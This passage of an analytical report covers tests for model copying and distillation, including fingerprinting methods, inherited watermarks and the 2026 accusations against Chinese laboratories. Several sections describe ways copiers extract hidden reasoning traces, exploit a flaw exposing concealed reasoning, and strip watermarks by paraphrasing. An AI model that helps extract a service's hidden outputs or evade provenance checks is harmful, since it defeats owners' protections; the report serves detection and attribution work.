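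The other test needs much less text but much more computing power. The owner takes a copy of its model saved near the end of training and repeats the rest of the training several times, with the same data in a different order each time. It then measures whether the text is more probable under the original model than under these retrained versions. For a tiny model trained on children's stories, 320 tokens gave p-values below 0.001. For a seven-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. The OLMo results were erratic because only two retrained versions were available. Fine-tuning also weakens the evidence, and in the children's-story experiments the test stopped working once the simulated copier had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as the original training used.

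### Prompts that force a choice

Most owners would prefer a test that takes hundreds of queries instead of millions. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts IPGuard's idea of testing near a decision boundary. Its method, LLMPrint, picks two words and searches for a prompt that makes the owner's model choose between them, with a slight preference for one. It repeats this for about 300 word pairs. A derivative should share most of these preferences, while an unrelated model should match only some by chance. The tester sets the decision threshold using the scores of models known to be unrelated.

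Hu and colleagues tested about 700 fine-tuned and quantised models descended from five base models. Using only text answers, LLMPrint identified 81 to 98% of the derivatives, depending on the base model and the type of modification, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. The derivatives it missed had generally become much worse at standard tests. Making the prompts for an eight-billion-weight model took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. Checking a suspect model took 28 minutes, because the tester sent each prompt 100 times to estimate the model's most likely word. The unrelated models were all derivatives of the other four base models, so the experiment did not measure how often LLMPrint would flag an independent model trained on nearly the same text as the owner's.

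*Stemma* uses multiple-choice questions so that a change in style matters less. The tester records the same choice whether a model answers "B" or explains at length why B is correct. The method selects 40 of 3,000 questions from a public exam-style collection. On each of the 40, the owner's model firmly gives the same wrong answer in whatever order the options appear, and an unrelated model rarely chooses that answer. The tester asks the suspect model each question with the options in four different orders, 160 queries in total, and counts how often it gives the same wrong answer as the owner's model.

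Selecting the questions makes a large difference. On 40 randomly chosen questions, a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its base model 32 times, and an unrelated model did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the chat version matched 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times. Over 770 pairs of models, Stemma caught 87.8% of the related pairs with the threshold set to flag 1% of the unrelated ones. In the earlier example of a market with 200 models and 4 copies, it would flag about 3.5 copies and 2 innocent models. That is far better than the query tests described at the start, but more than a third of the flagged models would still be innocent.

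### A shared base model or shared data

A tester who finds a strong resemblance still has to decide whether the suspect model inherited the owner's weights or merely learned from the same text. Wu and colleagues' TokenPrint method helps show how far a similarity score can help answer this question. For each prompt, it takes the 20 tokens that each model considers most likely to come next and divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one. If the two lists share 10 tokens, the score is 10/30, or about 0.33. Models with similar vocabularies overlap somewhat even when answering different prompts, so TokenPrint measures that background overlap and subtracts it.

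Wu and colleagues found that the effect of shared data extends across companies and designs. They compared Pythia models with others trained on the same text collection, using the corrected scores for final outputs. The Pythia models' scores averaged 0.35 with models from another company that used a different vocabulary, and 0.43 with models that had a fundamentally different architecture. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15.

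A very high TokenPrint score still points to inherited weights, but a middling one could also come from shared training data. The training order can help to decide between them, because the palimpsest test depends entirely on it, while it hardly affects TokenPrint. Pythia models scored 0.463 on TokenPrint when they had seen the same text in different orders, and 0.462 when the order was the same. If a model has a middling TokenPrint score and the palimpsest test finds a clear correlation with the owner's training order, this points to inherited weights. If there is no such correlation after many queries, shared data is more likely, although very heavy retraining could also have erased the correlation.

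TokenPrint can also narrow down a list of possible parents. For five of DeepSeek's small distilled models, it ranked the true base first once and second four times among 33 candidates. In the first-place case, it ranked a mathematics version of Qwen above close relatives. Its main scores come from the models' internal activity, which a customer cannot see. But Wu and colleagues could distinguish model families nearly as well using only the five most likely output tokens, which some commercial services reveal.

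### Comparing the methods

The most direct comparison is in *Stemma*, which tested its own method against four others. LLMmap learns to recognise models from their answers to selected questions. ZeroPrint, introduced in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), measures how much a model's answers change when a question is reworded. The second pair of columns covers models with changes to the surrounding system, such as added system prompts, role-play instructions and document searches.

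| Method | AUC, main test | Related pairs caught, main test | AUC, changed systems | Related pairs caught, changed systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% | 0.689 | 11.3% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7.1% | 0.551 | 0% |
| Nikolić and colleagues' test | 0.556 | 19.4% | 0.570 | 22.6% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19.4% | 0.670 | 20.8% |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.995 | 93.5% |

Each method's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of unrelated pairs. LLMPrint's result is very different from the 81 to 98% that Hu and colleagues reported. Much of the difference probably comes from mixing plain prompts and chat templates, since all four rival methods did better when the owner's model was also a chat model. Stemma's researchers chose the models and settings for their own comparison, so someone else needs to confirm the size of its lead.

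A shared benchmark makes such comparisons fairer. *Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeaFBench, which has 149 variants of seven base models and covers 13 kinds of modification. The reliability of these methods had been uncertain because modifications vary widely and there was no standard evaluation. *SetPrint* (November 2026) sends both models the same set of altered questions and compares how their answers change. It reported beating the other training-free, query-only methods it tested on LeaFBench.

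Most of these benchmarks test for one possible parent at a time, but a merged model has several. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of candidates, which should include every true parent with a probability the tester chooses. As with other similarity tests, the result depends on how well the tester has estimated how similar unrelated models are.

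### A suspect who resists

Nikolić and colleagues assume, as does *Stemma*, that the suspect does not adapt its model or service to defeat the test. *Stemma* acknowledges that a copier who knew which public collection the questions came from could change how the model answers them. Drawing on several collections or writing private questions would make this harder.

Hu and colleagues tested suspects who were trying to avoid detection. Those who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could evade it completely, but nearly all who knew only the general method were still caught. An owner therefore has to keep its prompts secret, and may need new ones after testing a suspect who records queries. The palimpsest test does not depend on secret prompts, but Kuditipudi and colleagues did not try it against a suspect who alters the service's answers.

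*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that defeated ten other identification schemes, but it does not cover any of the tests described here. Until researchers have tried as hard to defeat these newer tests, a negative result is weak evidence of innocence if the suspect expected to be tested.

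## From 2024: evidence that a model was trained on a rival's answers

When a rival has distilled the owner's model, training its own model on the answers instead of taking the weights, any evidence in the suspect model has to come from what it learned from those answers. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

Distillation can be legitimate. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses several rivals of misusing it, but also calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method" that companies apply to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or an open model's licence permits it. Adversarial distillation often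 involves covert access and a breach of the teacher model's terms of use.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

A developer that distils its own model can use the probability that the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. At each position in a text, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ p(v) · ln q(v), summed over every token v

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for the token and q(v) is the student's. Suppose that after "The sky today is" the teacher gives "grey" 60%, "cloudy" 30% and "clear" 10%. The student can learn all three numbers from this one position.

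A customer who receives only text sees a single word, say "cloudy". Training then reduces −ln q("cloudy"), the same calculation developers use to train on human writing, so the copier needs only the teacher's answers. If the service picks words according to the teacher's probabilities, "grey" will appear in about 60% of such answers, and a student trained on enough of them will approach the teacher's three probabilities.

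Withholding a model's output probabilities may do little to hinder a copier who is training a large student model. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), matching the teacher's output distribution raised the score of a student with 0.6 billion weights by 4.3 percentage points on a competition mathematics test, but students with four and eight billion weights gained nothing on that test.

### From style to ability

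In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford showed with *Alpaca* how cheap distillation from text could be. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and paid less than $500 to have OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more. Fine-tuning Meta's seven-billion-weight LLaMA on them cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The group restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its model to develop competitors.

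Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, reported that such comparisons were misleading. They trained models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But after this training, the score of a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights fell from 20 to 15 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. ChatGPT scored 31.

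The students had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before the training and 81% afterwards. Asked again, ChatGPT itself gave a list 83% of the time. The students gained ability more easily on a narrow task. Training on 6,000 ChatGPT examples written in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-weight model's score to 27. A strong resemblance in style can therefore be evidence of distillation, but it doesn't show that the rival gained much from it.

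Later work found that student models learn more when the text includes the teacher's reasoning trace, its written working before the final answer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a three-billion-weight Llama model on traces from three commercial models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
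| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The starting scores are very low, probably because the untrained model failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the improvement on GSM8K may reflect ability it already had. On the harder problems, adding traces raised scores by at most five points over questions and answers alone.

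Companies usually hide their models' full traces, and many services show a summary instead. The Llama student learned less from summaries than from full traces, but generally more than from answers alone. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways that copiers try to obtain the full traces, such as asking the model to critique someone else's reasoning or to explain how it grades an answer.

Copiers also want agent transcripts, which record each step a model takes while it uses websites or writes and runs programs. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained on transcripts that included the teacher's reasoning completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on simulated websites. When the reasoning was left out of the training transcripts, the student completed 33.6%. When each passage of reasoning was cut to 250 characters,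 it completed only 26.8%, perhaps because it learned to break off mid-thought. A service might therefore help a careless copier less by showing truncated reasoning than by showing none, though a careful copier would delete the fragments.

### Marks that pass from text to student

An owner that watermarks the text it sells can later look for the mark in a rival's model. In one common scheme, which Taori and colleagues used in Alpaca's public demo, the service uses a secret key and the last few tokens to choose a list of preferred next tokens, often a quarter of the vocabulary. It then slightly raises the scores of the tokens on that list. The list changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader notices no pattern, but anyone with the key can reconstruct every list and count how many of the text's tokens were on their lists.

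If a quarter of the vocabulary is preferred each time, unmarked text contains about 25% preferred tokens. For G preferred tokens out of N, the number of standard deviations above chance is

z = (G − 0.25·N) / √(N · 0.25 · 0.75)

In a passage of 100 tokens, 50 preferred tokens give z = 5.8. The exact p-value is about 7 in 100 million.

A student trained on marked text picks up a faint version of the same preference. Suppose that 25.5% of its tokens are preferred, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In 1,000 tokens that is 255 instead of 250, and chance alone produces a count at least that high more than a third of the time. In 225,000 tokens it is 1,125 more than expected, and the p-value is about 0.00000002. The tester therefore needs a lot of text, and that text must contain token sequences that also appeared in the marked text. The student can have learned a preference only after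 those sequences, because the lists of preferred tokens that follow different sequences are unrelated.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a watermark can reveal that one model was trained on another's answers. They used Llama 2 as the teacher and the original LLaMA as the student. The teacher generated 100,000 instructions and answers, and the researchers varied the share of the student's training data that was watermarked. They considered cases where the teacher's owner did or did not have the student's weights, and did or did not have records of the text the rival received.

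| | Query-only access | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has records of the text | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% of the data marked | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked |
| Owner has no records | p below 10⁻⁵ needs about 10% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |

If the owner has the student's weights, it runs marked text through the student and checks which token the student considers most likely at each position. If it can only query the student, it sends about 10,000 prompts and counts preferred tokens in the answers. Records help because the owner can test the student on the exact sequences it learned from. They were useful even when the rival had trained on only one in 20 of the recorded texts. In that case, with 5% of the training data marked, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁶.

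The tester's prompts are usually watermarked text too, and models often repeat phrases from a prompt, so the tester must exclude these repeats when measuring the watermark. When Sander and colleagues left them in, models that had never trained on watermarked text got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ in the query-only test. Excluding them raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models. A judge should therefore ask to see the same test run on independent models. *TextSeal* (2026), which takes a similar precaution, found that three different watermarks passed reliably to a student model through reasoning traces.

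These tests became more relevant in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several words would do, it uses a key and a few preceding words to choose between them instead of the usual random number, without favouring a list of words. Sander and colleagues found that students also inherited an earlier watermark of this type, but less strongly when the choice depended on more of the preceding text. Even with all the training text marked, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁷ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁸ with two and 0.002 with four.

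Claude's watermark has two other limits as evidence of distillation. It is sparse in code, because often only one token is correct, and coding is one of the abilities copiers most want. It also contains no information about the user, so it cannot show which account obtained the text.

### Weakening the mark, and strengthening it

A rival can weaken an inherited watermark by training the student further on other text. In one test by Sander and colleagues, a second round of fine-tuning on human writing raised the average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which would still be strong evidence. Rewriting the teacher's text before training is a more serious threat, and Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word removes its watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) distinguishes general methods, such as paraphrasing or translating into another language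 and back, from targeted ones that require knowing the type of watermark and how many preceding tokens it uses.

Rewriting a teacher's reasoning need not reduce what the student learns from it. *TraceForge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in a style already familiar to the student and kept the questions and answers the same. In two comparisons, students trained on the rewritten version scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher than students trained on the original. A copier might therefore rewrite a teacher's traces just to get a better student, and also remove much of the evidence of copying.

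Some researchers have designed marks to survive distillation. In Xu, Robey and colleagues' *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), the service uses a stand-in for the student model to predict which tokens would leave the most detectable trace after training, and favours those tokens. This gave stronger detection for the same loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and code, even when the student's architecture differed from the stand-in's.

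*Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a more sensitive test for owners who can only query the suspect model. It distilled 1,200 students with 24 architectures for each watermark setting. In one setting, with the threshold set to flag one in 1,000 innocent models, the new test caught 45% of the students and the baseline caught 1.3%. In another experiment, the new test caught at least 96% of each of four teachers' students, but with a looser threshold that would flag one in 20 innocent models.

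A rival can also use the teacher only as a grader, so that the student trains on the teacher's scores and not its text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) therefore marks the scores, by slightly favouring certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. Students trained on these scores came to favour the same forms and methods. The mark was still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

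Even a valid p-value only rules out chance. A developer may have collected watermarked answers from the web without knowing where they came from. The watermark can also pass through an intermediate model. *DITTO* (2025) trained an open model on watermarked text and found that its outputs carried a similar watermark. Another developer's model could then pick up the watermark by training on those outputs, and a forger could use the watermark to make text appear to come from the original owner's model.

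### When a model names the wrong developer

Public suspicion often starts when someone asks a model who made it and gets a rival's name. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) describes many reports that Moonshot's Kimi tended to say it was Anthropic's Claude. One explanation is that the developer trained Kimi on Claude's answers without removing those that named Claude.

Models commonly name the wrong developer. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models did so. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from Anthropic and four from DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI". If a model names different companies on different occasions, its answers are poor evidence that its developer trained it on a rival's answers, or of which rival's answers were used.

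Models from leading companies have made the same mistake. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Four newer reasoning models almost always identified their own model family correctly.

A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on a rival's answers, because its developer can filter the training data or state the model's name in the system prompt. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tried to measure distillation partly by pressing models to reveal another identity. Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers openly used GPT's outputs, did not get the highest score. Some identity errors are also just invented answers, according to the paper.

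The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot says that it is ChatGPT or Claude, and a model trained on enough of them may say the same when asked what it is. A wrong name therefore justifies looking further, especially if the model gives it often, in several languages and without leading questions, but it does not show that the developer queried the named model.

### Identifying the teacher from style

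In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's teacher from a short list of candidates. Matching sequences of words did not work reliably. Patterns in the parts of speech, such as a tendency to write an adjective, a noun and then a preposition, were more informative. A student asked about a new subject uses new words, but may keep the teacher's sentence structure.

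Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, made three versions of an open language model, each adapted to predict text from one model family (GPT, Claude or Gemini). Their method, ATLAS, attributes each text to the family whose version predicts it best, relative to how well that version predicts text from unrelated models. It also records how often none of the three versions predicts better than the original model. The table shows some of the results.

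| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | No version improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, distilled from GPT | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, distilled from Claude | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled from Gemini | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
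| Falcon3-7B, no reported distillation | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |

ATLAS identified the right teacher for all six students whose teachers were known. The results for the other models are harder to interpret, because ATLAS also misclassifies genuine text. When Ko and colleagues trained it on older models and tested it on newer ones, it attributed 32.5% of real Gemini texts and 13.7% of real GPT texts to Claude. When the subject matter was also new, these figures rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. A model's apparent resemblance to Claude may therefore partly reflect a resemblance to recent models in general. The two comparison models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, date from 2024, so they do not show how ATLAS would classify a recent model that had never been distilled.

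Leading chatbots can now identify the source of a text without being trained to do so. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 laboratories, and asked which laboratory's model had written each one. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right laboratory for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1% of the rest.

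Fable 5.2 and the two next-best detectors misattributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude, and most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. Elon Musk's testimony that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models is some independent evidence that Grok was trained on GPT's answers.

A detector may also default to a famous name when it does not recognise a model, and Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases where detectors attributed an open model's text to Claude. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are exceptions, because the detectors identified specific habits in their texts, such as dry wit, that they also found in Claude's writing but far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift.

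ATLAS attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, while Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77% to Moonshot. ATLAS's only options were GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it could not have picked Moonshot. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) has a similar limitation because its method picks the best match from a list of candidate teachers. A best match is meaningful only if the list includes the plausible innocent sources and the test allows "none of these" as a result.

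Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, address the second problem by training two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning traces and the other only on reference answers. The tester scores the suspect and the comparison models on how well they predict the teacher's reasoning, then uses the comparison models' scores to convert the suspect's score into a p-value. At a threshold of 0.02, the test identified every distilled suspect, but it was tried with only one teacher and one type of student. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) also relies on how well the suspect predicts the teacher's text, because models predict their training examples better than other text. Under either test, an independent model could look partly distilled if its training data included many of the teacher's answers from the web.

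### Direct use or contamination

A developer can easily acquire a rival's outputs without querying its model. Gudibande and colleagues queried ChatGPT for their 6,000 factual examples, but they collected their general conversations from a sharing website, a published dataset and public chat channels. Sander and colleagues mention another route, in which people paid to write training examples secretly use a chatbot.

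A model can also pick up a rival's style indirectly, by training with permission on a third model's output. *TraceForge* trained its trace-writing models only on examples from Qwen3.8-Max, whose terms allow this, and stresses that they had never been given any text from Claude or OpenAI. But Desai and colleagues' detectors attributed most of Qwen3.8-Max's writing to GPT. If Qwen did learn that style from GPT, a developer that trained on Qwen's output with permission could produce a model that writes like GPT without breaching any agreement with OpenAI.

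A very small p-value does not distinguish these cases, because it depends on how much text the owner tests as well as on how much the rival used. If stray web text raises a model's share of preferred tokens from 25% to 25.1%, the p-value is about 0.14 when the owner tests 225,000 tokens, but about 10⁻¹³ with ten million. An owner should therefore report the effect size and compare it with the effect in independent models trained on web text collected in the same period.

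Text that had never been public would provide stronger evidence. An owner with account records could test the suspect model on the answers sent to a suspected account and on answers sent to other customers for similar prompts. If the model shows a much stronger mark on the first set, or predicts that set much better, its developer probably trained on those answers. Sander and colleagues found that even unmarked text could give p-values around 10⁻³⁰ when the owner had the suspect's weights and exact records of the training text. The owner would also need to check that the account's user had not posted the answers online or sold them to someone else.

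A separate watermark key for each account would make the comparison simpler, much as DAWN gives different customers different wrong answers. Claude's watermark does not identify users, so it cannot be used this way.

To test for a permitted intermediary, the owner should include it among the candidate teachers. A student that learned from Qwen should share Qwen's own peculiarities as well as any that Qwen took from GPT. If a style appears suddenly in one release, the gradual build-up of chatbot text on the web is unlikely to explain it, but a new permitted teacher could. The developer can show whether there was one by producing the training data for that release and showing where it came from.

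## 2026: the distillation accusations against Chinese laboratories

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Most of the evidence they described came from account records, which can show that a company took a model's answers but rarely what it did with them.

### From February to June

On 12 February, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' models. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, and that some of the accounts involved were associated with DeepSeek employees. OpenAI also accused these employees of writing code to access American models, according to Just Security. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation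 attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google complained at about the same time that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests.

Anthropic gave much more detail on 23 February. It counted over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the three companies mainly wanted help with programming, tool use and reasoning. It said DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, which can guide a model's training without giving it text to imitate. Anthropic published totals and descriptions, but not the logs behind them.

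In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar accusation in memorandum NSTM-4. According to ASIS International, he described coordinated campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Anthropic had reported a similar number two months earlier, so the memorandum may partly repeat Anthropic's findings instead of confirming them independently. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of extracting about 28 million Claude responses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

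### Tracing accounts to a company

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but companies there can reach it through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and pass on their customers' requests. To find out who is collecting Claude's answers, Anthropic has to work out which accounts belong together and then who controls them.

Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. Suppose accounts A and B share a payment card, B and C use the same network address, and all three start and stop sending requests within the same minute. Any one of these links could be innocent, since colleagues often share a card or an office network, but together they suggest a single operator.

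The requests themselves can also link accounts. It is normal for a customer to ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, but when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on that request, someone is probably building a dataset.

Anthropic relied partly on request metadata, the technical information sent with each request, to identify the companies. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

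A match with a named employee is much stronger evidence than a match with a product plan. If ten laboratories could be behind a group of accounts and three of them have a coding model due that month, the timing narrows the list to those three but doesn't show which one is responsible. An employee might have acted without the company's approval, but someone experimenting alone would have little need for hundreds of accounts.

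Resellers make the totals less certain. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic later found that some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A model's owner therefore has to attribute each request separately, or it will blame one company for another's traffic. Anthropic has not explained how it divided the traffic on shared accounts.

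### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Within a week, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could impose sanctions within weeks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled K3 from American models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

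Bessent also mentioned watermarks. A watermark inherited from Claude's text would be better evidence that K3 was trained on Claude's answers than any account record. But Anthropic announced only in August that future Claude models would watermark their text, so K3 cannot have learned that watermark by July. A claim about a different watermark would need a published test result, with scores from independent models for comparison.

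Moonshot denied the accusation. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce said the American claims "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis. The ministry pointed to years of basic research by Chinese companies and to the very short intervals between American and Chinese releases. It also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard.

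The ministry can deny this accusation and call distillation common practice without contradicting itself. Its demand for evidence was also reasonable, because Kratsios had made a specific claim about K3 that outsiders could not check. But pointing out that many companies distil models does not answer the allegation that some used fraudulent accounts to do it.

People outside the Chinese government also doubted the claims. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some cited K3's technical innovations. The doubters included Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, and Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI. One objection was that only about two weeks separated Fable's release from K3's.

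Two weeks is far too short to train a model as large as K3 from scratch. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts its size at 2.8 trillion weights. Fable's answers therefore cannot have been used in most of K3's training. But developers often fine-tune a nearly finished model on another model's answers, and this stage can be short.

Moonshot could also have collected answers quickly. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had sent Claude almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, mostly to Opus, a less powerful model than Fable. At the same rate, one week would yield about 210,000 answers and leave another week for training and testing. For comparison, DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. Two weeks would therefore have been long enough for Fable to contribute something to K3, but not to be the source of most of K3's ability.

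Moonshot might have obtained Fable's answers before the public release, for instance through a customer with early access, but this is speculation. The timing argument also applies only to Fable, since older Claude models had been available for months and K3 could have learned much more from them.

### The September disclosures

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also said Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3, but their account of Moonshot does not explain how they know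 this.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States, and said China would take countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

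On 10 September, Anthropic published new accusations against seven companies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed to it | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's reasoning to train Qwen models; also used Claude for its own research |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers for training |
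| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed some customers' requests to Claude and collected its reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected Claude's reasoning, and used Claude to clean it and to grade outputs |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought records of other people's conversations with Claude |
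| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a reseller through a shell company to collect conversations |

Anthropic says that Moonshot's customers sometimes received Claude's answers when they thought they were using Kimi, and that these answers were obtained through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If so, a tester who queried Moonshot's service and found that "Kimi" wrote like Claude, or said it was Claude, might have been talking to Claude. In that case, the resemblance would be evidence about the service rather than about what Kimi had learned. A tester can avoid this problem by running the model's published weights, which The Decoder reports are available for K3.

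Anthropic's report gives little support to the government's claim about Fable. Anthropic describes the campaigns since February as targeting Opus-class models, and reports only one distillation case involving Fable or its more powerful Mythos models. The only company it describes as trying to distil Fable is Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up because of its safeguards. This does not refute the advisory, since the agencies may have information that Anthropic did not publish. But Anthropic is best placed to see who was using Fable, and it does not report that Moonshot distilled the model.

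OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern. By the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users. They exploited a flaw, since fixed, that exposed reasoning the service was supposed to hide.

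OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". The users averaged only four prompts each during the two-day peak, so OpenAI must have relied on links between accounts to identify an operator. It has not disclosed those links.

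The campaign cannot explain much about K3 either. It peaked more than a week after Moonshot launched the model, so answers collected at the peak could only have helped a later version or another model. OpenAI describes the activity in early July as low-level.

### Models that came out too late

Some of the advisory's claims do not fit the public release dates of the models it names. It states that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

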